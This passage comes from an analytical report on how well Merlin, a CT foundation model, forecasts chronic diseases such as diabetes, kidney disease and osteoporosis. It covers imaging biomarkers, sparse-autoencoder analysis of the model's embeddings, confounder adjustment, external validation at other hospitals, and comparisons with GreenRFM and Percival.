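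The model with the embedding had a higher AUROC than the Elixhauser baseline for 93 of the 131 outcomes, but the median gain was only 0.006. The median gain over age and sex alone was 0.012. Gains were larger for metabolic diseases, the group that includes diabetes, than for circulatory diseases. The same kind of table for Merlin, comparing age and sex with age, sex and scan, would answer much of the question.

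The Austrian study also shows that a small gain in AUROC can still matter, because an average over all pairs of patients can hide a useful difference between patients who otherwise look alike. For a combined outcome of death or diagnoses from two new disease groups, the embedding raised the AUROC only from 0.722 to 0.726. Ledebur and colleagues then compared patients of similar age and sex to whom the Elixhauser baseline gave the same risk, about 53%. Among the fifth whose risk the embedding raised most, 60.6% had the outcome, compared with 48.6% of the fifth whose risk it lowered most.

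### Which of the six diseases have passed the test?

Merlin's developers haven't published a comparison of its forecasts with ones based on age, sex and routine clinical data, so there is no evidence from Merlin itself on whether the scan adds anything. Other CT models and measurements provide evidence on this question for three of the six diseases.

| Disease | Evidence that CT adds to clinical data |
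|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Good for abdominal CT measurements added to the Framingham score, but only in healthy adults scanned without contrast |
| Ischemic heart disease | Suggestive: a gain of 0.04 over the medical record at Stanford, which may be due to chance |
| Diabetes | Partial: visceral fat beat questionnaires in men, but nobody combined the two or included blood sugar |
| Hypertension | None |
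| Chronic kidney disease | None |
| Osteoporosis | None for forecasts |

It would be especially hard for a scan to improve on routine data for hypertension and kidney disease, because clinics already measure the quantities that define them. A blood pressure reading takes a minute, and one slightly below the threshold is already a warning of hypertension. For kidney disease, the natural baseline is a blood test of kidney function, which many patients have before they receive contrast. A scan score would have to identify people at risk whose current values still look normal.

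Osteoporosis is the most promising of the three untested diseases, because a scan shows the bone itself. In the Korean study, the density of a lumbar vertebra on CT distinguished people with osteoporosis on a DXA test from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.91 in men and 0.92 in women. But the study detected existing disease, and many participants had chosen to have the DXA test. The usual clinical tool, FRAX, estimates the ten-year risk of a fracture from age, sex, weight, earlier fractures and other factors. Its published accuracy can't be compared with Merlin's 0.80, because Merlin forecasts a diagnosis instead of a fracture. Older women make up a large share of people with osteoporosis, so age and sex alone would already predict it well.

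## What in the scan could reveal a disease years ahead?

Signs of chronic disease tend to appear on an abdominal CT scan years before a diagnosis. Calcium builds up in the aorta, fat collects around the organs and in the liver, muscles shrink and vertebrae lose density. Researchers understand the biology of these signs fairly well but know much less about which of them Merlin uses.

### Five signs and the diseases they precede

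Calcium in the aorta is the late result of a slow process. Cholesterol-carrying particles lodge in the artery wall, immune cells gather around them, and cells in the wall eventually deposit calcium, much as bone cells do. The deposits appear on CT as bright specks. The same process usually affects arteries throughout the body, so people with a calcified aorta are more likely to have narrowed heart arteries, often years before a heart attack. A calcified aorta is also stiffer, which raises the upper blood pressure reading.

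Visceral fat is closely linked to type 2 diabetes. It releases fatty acids and inflammatory substances, partly into the veins that lead to the liver, and the body gradually responds less to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The pancreas can compensate for many years by producing more insulin. Blood sugar rises only when the pancreas can no longer keep up, so the fat can be visible on a scan long before a blood test shows diabetes.

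The liver stores fat when it takes in or makes more than it can burn or export. A fatty liver releases extra sugar and fat into the blood, which promotes diabetes and atherosclerosis. On a scan without contrast, a healthy liver measures about 60 HU and a very fatty one less than 40. Contrast brightens the liver by an amount that varies between patients, so liver fat is harder to measure in a collection like Stanford's.

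Muscle absorbs much of the sugar that enters the blood after a meal, and its pull on the skeleton helps keep bones strong. *Deep learning reveals relationships between muscle and adipose tissue* (Chaudhari, 2026) analyzed routine abdominal CT scans of 10,835 people without a cancer diagnosis. Muscle area declined by 5–10% per decade of age, and older people had more visceral fat relative to fat under the skin. Muscle quality matters too, because fat can build up between the muscles. *Hidden Muscle Fat Poses Danger to Heart, Metabolism* (RSNA, 2026), which describes an MRI study, links low physical activity to more of this fat and less lean muscle. Its images show people of about the same age and body mass index whose muscles look very different.

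Low vertebral density is a special case because it is part of osteoporosis. The body constantly breaks down and rebuilds bone, but with age breakdown outpaces rebuilding, especially after menopause. The spongy interior of the vertebrae thins early because it has a large surface where this can happen. A correct five-year forecast of osteoporosis may therefore often come from measuring bone loss that is already present but undiagnosed.

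These signs often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a forecast depends on. AuntMinnie's *AI can opportunistically screen for metabolic syndrome* describes 7,785 adults who had a CT scan to screen for colorectal cancer. Of these, 738 had metabolic syndrome, a combination of abdominal obesity, high blood pressure and unhealthy levels of blood sugar and fats. Muscle, visceral fat, liver fat and calcification all differed between adults with and without the syndrome. Most of the signs also change with age. One way to account for this is to compare each person with others of the same age, sex and height, using reference curves like those in RSNA's *AI Model Analyses Body Composition to Predict Health Risks*.

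### How much can the outline of the body reveal?

At RSNA's annual meeting in November 2026, a team led by the radiologist Ayis Pyrros presented a model that estimates disease risk from the shape of the abdomen alone. Healthcare in Europe's *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* (2026) describes the method. Software traced the skin on 23,479 abdominal CT scans and took 165 measurements of each outline, such as its width, depth and circumference at different heights. A neural network learned to use these to estimate 10 CT measurements and the probabilities of 13 diseases and other outcomes, with no information about age or sex. The team tested it on 24,913 scans from Merlin's public dataset.

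Hall (2026), in *Can AI-Enabled Volumetric Tissue Segmentation Be an Alternative to CT Biomarkers*, reports AUROCs of 0.951 for visceral obesity, 0.836 for osteoporosis, 0.801 for death, 0.799 for heart failure and 0.72 for type 2 diabetes. The diabetes result equals Merlin's, which fits the idea that Merlin's diabetes forecast relies mainly on a coarse feature, such as the amount of abdominal fat.

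However, the two results may not measure the same thing. Merlin's public dataset contains scans and reports but no record of later deaths, so Pyrros's team may have checked some of its estimates against risks calculated from the full CT scan instead of the patients' actual outcomes.

The osteoporosis result is surprising, because Pyrros said bone density and arterial calcium were harder to estimate from body shape. A likely explanation is that the outline reveals a person's sex and build, and osteoporosis is most common in slight, older women. A model can then rank people fairly well by osteoporosis risk without images of their bones.

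A second study looked at the quality of fat rather than its amount. On CT, quality usually means density, since inflamed or scarred fat measures slightly higher in Hounsfield units than healthy fat. RSNA's *AI Tool Measures Fat on CT to Spot Common Deadly Disorder* (2026) reports a significant association between fat quality on abdominal CT scans and the clinical stage of patients' disease. Because these patients were already ill, the association doesn't establish that fat quality gives early warning.

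### What does Merlin itself use?

Blankemeier and colleagues examined what in a scan affects Merlin's scores for two findings already present, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and enlarged spleen, but not for its five-year forecasts. They used counterfactual images, which are versions of a scan that software alters until the model's score for a finding goes up or down. The altered areas suggest what the score depends on. If a higher score for pleural effusion comes with more fluid in the image, the model is probably responding to the fluid and not to a drainage tube, for example.

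In a November 2026 follow-up in *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues from the same Stanford group split Merlin's embeddings into separate features and tested which were associated with later diagnoses. They did the same with embeddings that two other models produced from radiology reports and laboratory results.

These results come from the pretrained Merlin, without the fine-tuning for the five-year forecast. They therefore show what information the embedding contains, but not how much weight the six forecasting heads give to each part of it.

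### Splitting an embedding into features

An embedding is hard to read because no single number in it stands for calcium or fat. *Beyond Explainability*, an introduction to the subject, attributes this to superposition. A network has to represent more patterns than it has numbers, so it spreads each pattern over many numbers that other patterns also use.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and each unit of aortic calcium added (1, 0) to it while each unit of visceral fat added (0.6, 0.8). A scan with one unit of calcium and two of fat would then have the embedding (2.2, 1.6). The first number depends on both calcium and fat, so neither amount can be calculated from it alone. But anyone who knew the two directions could calculate both from the full embedding.

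A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns such directions from data. For Merlin's embeddings, it works as follows:

1. It standardizes each of the 2,048 numbers by subtracting the average across scans and dividing by the standard deviation.
2. It multiplies the result by a table of learned weights, which gives a score for each of 8,192 possible features.
3. It keeps the 40 highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
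4. It multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a list of 2,048 numbers, and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding.

In symbols, if x is the standardized embedding, W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants,

z = xW + b, and rebuilt x = Top40(z) × V + c.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version. The limit of 40 separates the features, because the network can best rebuild thousands of different scans from so few parts if each part stands for something that recurs as a unit, such as a calcified aorta. Two findings that nearly always occur together may still end up in one feature.

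Holland and colleagues also required the first 128 features to rebuild the embedding as well as possible on their own, and did the same for the first 512 and the first 2,048. This pushes broad patterns into the first 128 features and leaves finer details for the later ones.

Training produced 343 usable features for the CT images. They preserved over 90% of the variation in the embeddings and nearly all of the embeddings' predictive power. In Stanford patients excluded from training, the average AUROC for predicting later diagnoses was 0.73 with either the features or the embeddings. At a community hospital, it was 0.70 with the features and 0.71 with the embeddings.

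### Testing the features against 141 later diagnoses

The team started with 1,278 possible diagnoses, ranked them by how well the embeddings predicted them, and kept 141 of the top 150. The results therefore apply to diseases that are relatively easy to predict. The 141 include hypertension, ischemic heart disease, atherosclerosis and chronic kidney disease, which all have close counterparts among the six diseases Merlin forecasts.

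A patient counted as a case if the first code for the disease appeared between one and four years after the scan. A patient counted as disease-free if they had at least four years of records and no code for it. Leaving out the first year improves on Merlin's labels because it removes many cases in which the scan itself led to the diagnosis. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining cases may still be existing disease that nobody had recorded.

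For every pair of feature and diagnosis, they fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of the diagnosis = α + β × feature score.

The feature score is in standard deviations, so e^β is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds are multiplied for each standard deviation increase. If the odds ratio is 1.5 and an average patient has a 10% risk, a patient two standard deviations above average has 2.25 times the odds, and therefore a 20% risk.

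Testing 604,185 pairs at the usual threshold of P = 0.05 would produce about 30,000 false positives by chance. The team therefore divided 0.05 by the number of pairs and accepted only P values up to 0.0000000828. It also kept only associations with higher risk.

| Source of the features | Features | Pairs tested | Significant associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT images | 343 | 48,363 | 2,251 (4.65%) |
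| Radiology reports | 3,315 | 467,415 | 858 (0.18%) |
| Laboratory results | 627 | 88,407 | 1,354 (1.53%) |
| Total | 4,285 | 604,185 | 4,463 (0.74%) |

Image features had significant associations about 25 times as often as report features. The report features are much more specific, so many of them probably apply to few patients, and a rare feature needs a very strong association to pass such a strict threshold. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that images contain 25 times as much information.

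Merlin had been pretrained on the same 15,331 scans used for this search, so the results in other patients are more informative. Of the 4,463 associations, 69.3% reappeared in 3,667 other Stanford patients and 74.3% in 17,224 patients at the community hospital. The Mayo Clinic had too few laboratory results, so the team tested only the associations with image and report features there, and 54.7% reappeared. These checks used a less strict threshold than the original search because each association had already passed that one. Associations with features for diseased arteries reappeared especially often. For three of these features, 93% to 99% of the associations with cardiovascular disease reappeared in each group.

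The community hospital's result calls for some caution, because few of its patients had records long enough to count as free of disease. For ischemic heart disease, 90% of the hospital's scans had no usable label, and 39% of the labeled scans were cases, compared with 12% in the original Stanford group. The team also treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent, which makes the P values somewhat too small.

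### Adjusting for confounders

Even an association that reappears everywhere can be due to a confounder, something that makes a scan feature and a later disease go together without a direct link. In a hypothetical group of 400 older and 600 younger patients, 300 of the older ones and 60 of the younger ones have aortic calcium. Whether or not they have calcium, 20% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones will develop kidney disease. Overall, 17.5% of patients with calcium develop the disease, compared with 7.3% of those without it. Calcium seems to more than double the risk, although it makes no difference within either age group.

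With one confounder and two age groups, comparing patients within each group solves the problem. Holland and colleagues had up to 16 confounders for each diagnosis: age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use, smoking and up to ten other features associated with the same diagnosis. They used double machine learning, which can allow for complicated relationships among so many variables. Its model is

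log odds of the diagnosis = θT + r(W).

T is the score of the feature under study and W stands for all the confounders. The function r(W) is the part of the risk that depends on the confounders, and e^θ is the adjusted odds ratio. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the scans into five parts. On four of them, train one set of decision trees to estimate r(W), and another to estimate m(W), the feature score one would expect from the confounders.
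2. For each scan in the fifth part, calculate the leftover score, T − m(W). For aortic calcium, this is roughly the amount by which a patient has more or less than expected for someone of the same age, sex, weight and so on.
3. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once. Then find the θ for which leftover scores have no remaining relationship with the errors in predicted risk.

The last step means solving

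Σ (Y − p) × (T − m(W)) = 0,

where Y is 1 for patients who received the diagnosis and 0 for the others, p is the risk predicted by the model, and the sum runs over all scans. The method is "double" because it models both the disease and the feature. Small errors in either model then have little effect on θ. Using separate scans for training and calculation keeps the trees from fitting chance patterns in the patients they are applied to.

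Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations, or 26.8%, survived adjustment at Stanford. At the Mayo Clinic, 20.7% of the associations tested did. The losses varied greatly between features:

| Image feature | Associated diagnoses | Still associated after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained pattern (I87) | 96 | 52 |
| Free fluid in the abdomen (I21) | 68 | 14 |
| Enlarged spleen (I65) | 48 | 30 |

Free fluid in the abdomen is common in many kinds of severe illness. It was associated with nearly half of the 141 diagnoses, but most of those links weakened once the team allowed for signs of the underlying illness. This supports the concern that Merlin's five-year forecasts partly measure general illness.

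### Aortic calcium and later kidney disease

The appearance of the kidneys was a poor guide to later chronic kidney disease. Shrunken kidneys and kidneys with many cysts, as described in radiology reports, had only modest associations with later kidney diagnoses, and these associations didn't reappear reliably. Kidneys can look normal even when they work poorly. Aortic calcification (I109), by contrast, was associated with 10 of the 13 kidney outcomes.

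Four of the ten associations remained after adjustment. Calcium may be a sign of damage to small arteries that also supply the kidneys. But diabetes and hypertension can cause both calcified arteries and kidney disease. Neither was among the six standard confounders, although some of the other features may partly reflect them. Failing kidneys can also speed up calcification by disturbing the body's balance of calcium and phosphate. In that case, the scan would show a consequence of undiagnosed kidney disease.

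Blood tests were a better guide to kidney outcomes than the aorta was. A laboratory feature for high levels of urea and similar waste products kept 8 of its 11 associations with those outcomes.

### I87, a feature nobody can explain

The image feature I87 was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and these covered all 11 groups of diseases. The team can't identify what I87 represents. Of the 96 associations, 91 reappeared in the other Stanford patients, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic.

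To find where the signal came from, Holland and colleagues took 15 scans with high I87 scores and covered one small cube at a time with uniform gray. The score fell most when they covered the spleen, the liver, the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine) or the veins that carry blood from the gut and spleen to the liver. I87 was also more common in patients who had had their gallbladder removed. But among patients with similar liver disease or surgical history, those with higher I87 scores still had more heart attacks in several of the groups compared.

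Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may have learned a previously unrecognized sign of disease throughout the body. I87 could instead combine several ordinary findings. Its number suggests that it is one of the first 128 features, which training forces to represent broad patterns, so its links with many diseases are less remarkable than they seem. The timing of the contrast could also explain the signal, which was found in the liver, spleen and their veins, because contrast reaches these areas later when the heart pumps weakly.

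The feature might also depend on chance in training. Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that rare features can change drastically when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder, while common ones are more stable. A broad feature like I87 may well be stable. Retraining the autoencoder several times would test this and take little compute.

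### What the radiology reports leave out

To name each feature, the team gave a language model the reports of 20 patients whose scans scored high on that feature and 20 whose scans scored near zero, and asked what set the first group apart. The team then had the model use this description to sort 40 other patients, half from each group, in random order. They counted a feature as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of these patients correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

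Of the image features associated with later disease, 52.5% passed. Holland and colleagues conclude that nearly half of these features reflect something that radiologists don't consistently document. One such feature, I76, was associated with later sepsis and pneumonia. When radiologists looked at the scans, they saw badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports hadn't consistently described.

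This is some of the best evidence that Merlin's embedding contains information that its training reports don't. But failing the test doesn't prove that a feature is absent from the reports. The feature may combine several findings that the language model couldn't summarize in one sentence, or reflect something of no medical interest, such as a scanner setting.

Diseased arteries allow a more direct comparison between images and reports. Five image features for calcified or narrowed arteries, taken together, had an odds ratio of 2.28 for later dementia, which fell to 1.41 after adjustment. Seven report features for the same condition had an odds ratio of 1.61, which fell to 0.93 after adjustment, so no association with higher risk remained. The images may show how much calcium there is, while a report often only mentions that it is present.

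### Do the features improve on published markers?

Holland and colleagues also tested whether the features add information beyond known disease markers. For 21 of the diagnoses, an AI agent screened 342,647 papers and found 411 published markers that the team could reconstruct from its data, such as low albumin or a liver score based on blood tests. A baseline model for each diagnosis combined these markers with age, sex and race. A second model added ten of the new features.

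In the other Stanford patients and the community hospital's patients combined, the average AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.774. Assuming the same bell curves as before, sensitivity at 80% specificity would rise from about 54% to 59%. If 150 of 1,000 patients develop a disease, the second model would find about seven more of them than the first.

| Later diagnosis | Published markers | With ten added features |
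|---|---|---|
| Heart failure with preserved pumping function | 0.824 | 0.854 |
| Sepsis | 0.673 | 0.706 |
| Dementia | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.840 | 0.842 |

This is the closest the team has come to testing Merlin's information against routine clinical data. It doesn't show what the scan alone adds, because the ten features could come from images, reports or laboratory results. For heart failure, three of the five new markers the team highlights are laboratory features, and the other two are an enlarged spleen and I87. A model with only the image features added would show the scan's own contribution.

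### Prediction and cause

Adjustment accounts only for confounders that researchers have measured and included. For example, the association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer remained after automatic adjustment in all four groups of patients. But the team had excluded any confounder whose correlation with the feature was 0.35 or higher, to avoid adjusting for a consequence of the feature or a near copy of it. This rule also excluded signs of the liver disease that often enlarges the spleen. When the team added cirrhosis and other liver findings by hand, the association weakened. Holland and colleagues note that their results depend on where they set the correlation limit.

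The contributions to a single patient's forecast are even harder to interpret. In one of the team's examples, a model using features from all three sources estimated a 62-year-old man's risk of chronic kidney disease at 74.9%. Signs of severe atherosclerosis raised his score the most. A feature for low blood albumin with signs of organ failure lowered it, even though that combination isn't protective. The feature overlaps with several others in the model, so its weight partly corrects for theirs.

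A marker can predict a disease without causing it, but whether it is a cause matters for treatment. Losing weight reduces visceral fat and has prevented diabetes in randomized trials, so visceral fat is probably one of its causes. Aortic calcium is mainly a record of past damage. Statins lower the risk of a heart attack, but they don't remove calcium from the arteries and may increase it. A patient's calcium score could therefore rise while treatment is working.

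## Do the forecasts hold up at other hospitals and in other teams' hands?

Merlin's developers have published no test of the five-year forecasts outside Stanford. Blankemeier and colleagues ran the model on 44,098 scans from three other sites, but those tests covered findings already present on the day of the scan. The forecasts' AUROC of 0.757 comes from Stanford patients whose scans the team kept out of training.

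The test on chest scans measured whether Merlin could recognize present findings, not whether it could forecast chronic disease. Readers of NIH's announcement could conclude otherwise, because it describes the five-year forecast and then moves directly to chest scans as a harder challenge for the same model.

### What did the outside tests cover?

| Site | Abdominal scans | Chest scans | Merlin's lead over the next-best model (abdominal findings) |
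|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in another state | 6,997 | 0 | 34.4% |
| 2, in California | 25,997 | 0 | 15.7% |
| 3, in California | 4,872 | 6,243 | 8.9% |

(These counts add up to 11 more than the stated total, which makes no practical difference.)

For the abdominal scans, the team used Merlin without further training. The model compared each scan with short phrases such as "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites", and marked the finding as present or absent based on which phrase matched better. Across 30 findings, the average F1 score was 0.741 at Stanford and 0.647 (95% interval 0.607 to 0.678) on the first external set, from another university medical center. Merlin still did well on large, obvious findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged spleen, but did worse on subtle ones, such as appendicitis and enlarged lymph nodes.

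Merlin's leads in the table come from the same kind of test. Merlin beat models adapted from two-dimensional images at every site, but its lead doesn't show how well it performed, because a lead can stay large while both models get worse.

An F1 score also depends on the cutoff between "present" and "absent". The Stanford test had equal numbers of positive and negative scans for each finding, and in such a test, calling every finding present would give 0.667. Merlin could still be useful with a score of 0.647, because a model can rank scans well and still get a low F1 if all its scores shift at a new hospital. Similarly, Merlin's forecasts might still rank patients correctly elsewhere, while a risk cutoff chosen at Stanford flags far too many or far too few of them.

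For the chest scans, the team kept Merlin's network fixed and trained one new output layer. Merlin's AUROC was on average 12.3% higher than those of three models built for chest CT, although it only equaled that of the best one, CT-FM. This is a good result for the embedding, since Merlin's pretraining data included no full chest scans. But training the new layer required labeled examples of the new task.

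### Why performance changes between hospitals

Blankemeier and colleagues attribute the differences between sites largely to patient age, slice thickness, scanner manufacturer and how radiologists write reports. All four could affect the forecasts, though not equally.

The same liver can look smoother, grainier or slightly denser on another manufacturer's scanner. A network trained mostly on one hospital's scanners may treat these differences as signs of disease.

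Small calcium deposits stand out less in thick CT slices. Suppose a speck of calcium in the aorta is 1 mm thick and measures 500 HU, and the contrast-filled blood around it measures 150 HU. A 1 mm slice through the speck shows 500 HU, but a 5 mm slice averages the speck with 4 mm of blood and shows 220 HU. Resampling the scan to Merlin's 3 mm grid can't restore the lost detail. Forecasts that depend on small calcium deposits may therefore transfer less well to hospitals that use thick slices than forecasts that depend on the amount of abdominal fat.

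The spread of patients' ages can change a forecast's AUROC even if the images are identical in quality. According to *GreenRFM*, the standard deviation of age is 19.5 years in the Stanford collection and 13.5 years among patients who had abdominal scans at a hospital in Anhui, China. If the odds of a disease double with every 14 years of age, as in the earlier example, age alone gives an AUROC of 0.75 at Stanford and 0.68 in a group with Anhui's spread of ages. A forecast that relied mainly on age could therefore lose 0.07 in Anhui, even if the network read the scans there equally well.

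Radiologists' reporting habits affect which answers researchers count as correct. The GreenRFM team had Chinese radiologists re-read 554 chest scans that another hospital's reports had labeled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest. By their own hospital's standards, they would have reported the hernia in only 188 (34%). A model that learned the other hospital's standard would appear to make many mistakes at theirs.

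A test of the forecasts would use diagnosis codes instead of reports, but doctors' habits affect both. A hospital that offers more DXA tests will give more patients a code for osteoporosis, even if their CT scans look no different from those of patients at other hospitals.

Contrast is another likely cause. *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) tested Merlin on disease that was already present at two centers, using either scans without contrast or examinations with several contrast phases.

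| Organ | Center 1, no contrast | Center 1, several phases | Center 2, no contrast | Center 2, several phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Spleen | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Pancreas | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

All the AUROCs were lower without contrast, and the difference was very large for the pancreas at the second center. Nearly all of Stanford's scans used contrast, but scans for kidney stones usually don't. The forecasts could be considerably less accurate for patients scanned without contrast, and the Stanford data include too few of them to check.

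### Tests of Merlin by other teams

The GreenRFM team also ran Merlin on 14,038 contrast-enhanced abdominal scans taken at the Anhui hospital between 2021 and 2023. The hospital used only GE scanners and mostly 5 mm slices. Merlin's average AUROC for 30 findings present at the time of the scan was 0.603, compared with 0.732 for the team's own model. Several of these findings are signs of the diseases Merlin forecasts.

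| Finding | Positive scans | Merlin | GreenRFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty liver | 1,005 | 0.560 | 0.867 |
| Atherosclerosis | 536 | 0.589 | 0.643 |
| Coronary calcium | 111 | 0.490 | 0.776 |
| Aortic valve calcium | 29 | 0.445 | 0.733 |
| Low bone density | 25 | 0.525 | 0.676 |

Merlin scored close to chance on most of these, which looks bad for the forecasts. However, the last two rows are based on very few patients, and the developers of a competing model ran the test. Merlin also scored only 0.561 for recognizing that a surgeon had removed the gallbladder, a finding it handled well on its own team's first external set. Local standards hardly affect whether a gallbladder counts as missing, so the wording of the phrases or the preparation of the scans may explain part of the drop.

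*Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) reports similarly weak results for Merlin on scans from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Merlin's AUROC was 0.597 for metastatic cancer on abdominal scans with contrast, and 0.535 for lung nodules and 0.618 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) on chest scans without contrast. The chest results are much weaker than those in Merlin's own paper, probably because Merlin had no new output layer here and instead matched scans with phrases.

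The five-year forecast doesn't use phrases, so the embedding may hold up better than these tests suggest. In the Stanford group's follow-up study, Merlin's embeddings predicted later diagnoses almost as well at a community hospital as at Stanford, but the study didn't use the six fine-tuned forecasting heads.

### How much does local training help?

The GreenRFM team adapted its own model to the Anhui hospital in several ways and tested each version on 2,808 scans it had set aside.

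| Adaptation to the hospital | Average AUROC for present findings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.705 |
| Adjust only how the network scales its internal signals | 0.714 |
| Train a new output layer on local labels | 0.768 |
| Both of these | 0.786 |
| Train a new model on local data only | 0.804 |
| Train the whole existing model further on local data | 0.821 |

Rescaling mainly corrects for differences between scanners, and it improved the forecasts by less than 0.01. Local labels helped much more, so the team concludes that reporting standards matter more than equipment at this hospital. But a new output layer can also compensate for some differences between scanners, and the team acknowledges that the experiment doesn't isolate single causes.

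A hospital that wants to use Merlin's forecasts might therefore do better by retraining the six heads on its own patients. This would be much harder than it was in Anhui, where the labels came from existing reports, because training the forecasting heads requires diagnosis codes from the years after each scan.

### GreenRFM's forecasts for the same patients

GreenRFM appears to be the only other model with a published result on Merlin's five-year data. Yingtai Li and colleagues, mainly at the University of Science and Technology of China, built it to run on modest hardware. Its image network has 33 million weights, and pretraining takes 24 hours on one graphics processor.

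The pretraining differs from Merlin's. The team first uses a language model to record from each radiology report whether each of 30 findings is present, absent or uncertain. It then trains the image network to recognize these findings before training it to match scans with reports.

For the forecast, the team trained on 656 of the 2,488 five-year scans and tested on 1,243. It masked unusable labels, as Merlin's developers had done.

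| Model | Average AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GreenRFM, whole network fine-tuned | 0.759 (0.736–0.780) |
| GreenRFM, network fixed, new output layer only | 0.753 (0.731–0.775) |
| Same network from scratch, fully trained | 0.721 |
| Same network from scratch, new output layer only | about 0.59 |
| Merlin, as reported by its own team | 0.757 (0.743–0.772) |

The paper gives no separate figures for the six diseases in its text or tables, so it is unclear from the average whether osteoporosis was again the easiest to forecast and diabetes the hardest.

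GreenRFM's and Merlin's scores are only partly comparable. The GreenRFM team copied Merlin's 0.757 from the manuscript instead of running Merlin again, so it couldn't test the difference on the same patients. The stated splits also differ, although the earlier calculation suggests that Merlin's team probably used the same larger test set. In any case, a difference of 0.002 is far too small to rank the two models.

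GreenRFM's interval extends 0.022 in each direction and Merlin's only 0.0145, although both probably come from the same test scans. The likely reason is the one suspected earlier, that Merlin's interval treats the six results as if they came from unrelated patients. If errors in the six results have an average correlation of ρ, the correct width is about

width for unrelated patients × √(1 + 5ρ).

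A correlation of 0.26 would turn 0.0145 into 0.022. This is plausible for six diseases in the same people.

The result confirms that a forecasting score of about 0.76 doesn't depend on one team's network or training method. But both models used the same patients and diagnosis codes, so it isn't evidence that the forecasts hold up at another hospital. Undiagnosed disease at the time of the scan, or the loss of patients who left Stanford, would affect both models in much the same way.

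GreenRFM's network was trained on 30 findings that radiologists already report, including atherosclerosis, coronary calcium, fatty liver and low bone density. The network was then kept fixed, and a simple output layer on top of it forecast disease about as well as Merlin did. The forecast may therefore need little beyond ordinary findings, although the network could also have learned to detect age and body size.

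Pretraining made less difference here than in the Stanford experiments. The network trained from scratch reached 0.721, while Merlin's much larger ResNet152 reached 0.64 without pretraining. A small network has fewer weights to memorize 656 scans with, so part of Merlin's advantage over the version without pretraining may arise because that network is too large to train from scratch on so few scans.

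### Other models and other uses of the data

Most teams that have reused Merlin's released scans study disease that is already present. *Merlin Plus* is about finding tumors. *CT-IDP* (2026) uses software to measure organs and tissue densities, then classifies 22 findings from those measurements. Compared with a neural network that processes the images directly, this method's AUROC was 0.156 higher for fatty liver and 0.141 higher for a widened abdominal aorta, but 0.080 lower for bowel obstruction. Fatty liver often precedes diabetes, so the same measurements would be worth testing on the five-year labels. A model based on organ measurements would also be easier for a doctor to check than one based on an embedding.

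*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews many recent CT models. Several, including Jolia, VoxelFM and Astra, used Merlin's scans in training. The review describes tests of current findings and report writing, but no five-year forecasts of chronic disease.

Pillar-0 is a group of models for CT and breast MRI trained on one academic center's archive. Users keep its embeddings fixed and train new output layers for each task, so testing it on the 2,488 five-year scans would take little work. It isn't clear that Pillar-0 would do better than Merlin. In the two-center benchmark, on scans without contrast from the second center, it scored higher than Merlin for the pancreas (0.79 against 0.62) but slightly lower for the liver (0.69 against 0.71).

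### Percival

In October 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania led by Cameron Beeche and Walter Witschey published Percival, a separate model with the same aim, in *npj Digital Medicine*. Percival was trained on about 400,000 CT scans of about 50,000 patients, according to Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026). The data come from the Penn Medicine BioBank, which holds information on more than 350,000 people from one health system.

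Percival was trained on far more scans than Merlin, but they average eight per patient. People who need that many scans are probably sicker than most, and eight scans of one person contain less information about how people differ than single scans of eight people.

Penn Medicine reports that Percival found traces of several chronic conditions, including chronic kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The radiologist Charles Kahn, a co-author, says Percival can also predict disease progression and major heart and liver complications. The announcement gives no time horizon, accuracy figures or results from another health system. The "traces" of kidney disease could also be disease the patient already had. The announcement therefore gives no basis for comparing Percival's forecasts with Merlin's.

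The only comparison it mentions is with TotalSegmentator, which it calls a similar model. Percival flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably. But TotalSegmentator is software for outlining organs, so this isn't a demanding test for a model meant to recognize disease.

Percival is still in preclinical testing. The team hopes to test it further in early 2027 and is looking at larger datasets from several institutions. The code for both Percival and Merlin is public, so an outside hospital could run both models on the same patients.

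### What would a proper external test need?

The outside team should first test the fine-tuned Stanford model unchanged, including its six heads. Retraining any part of it on local patients would test whether the method works elsewhere, rather than whether the original scores do. That test is useful too, but it needs its own held-out patients and a separate report.

The labels should use the same diagnosis codes as Stanford's and the same five years of later records. Records from an insurer or a national health system would be better than one hospital's, because they still cover patients who move to another hospital. A second analysis could leave out diagnoses made in the first year, as the Stanford group's follow-up study did.

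The test also needs enough progressors. If the true AUROC is 0.757 and 10% of patients with usable labels develop the disease, the Hanley–McNeil formula used earlier gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06 with 100 progressors. That is too wide to distinguish a forecast that holds up from one that has lost much of its accuracy. With 400 progressors the interval shrinks to about ±0.03, but this requires 4,000 patients with usable labels for each disease, drawn from a much larger set of scans.

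An AUROC alone would miss a shift in all the scores, so the team should also check calibration. A common method fits

log odds of the disease = a + b × log odds from the model's score.

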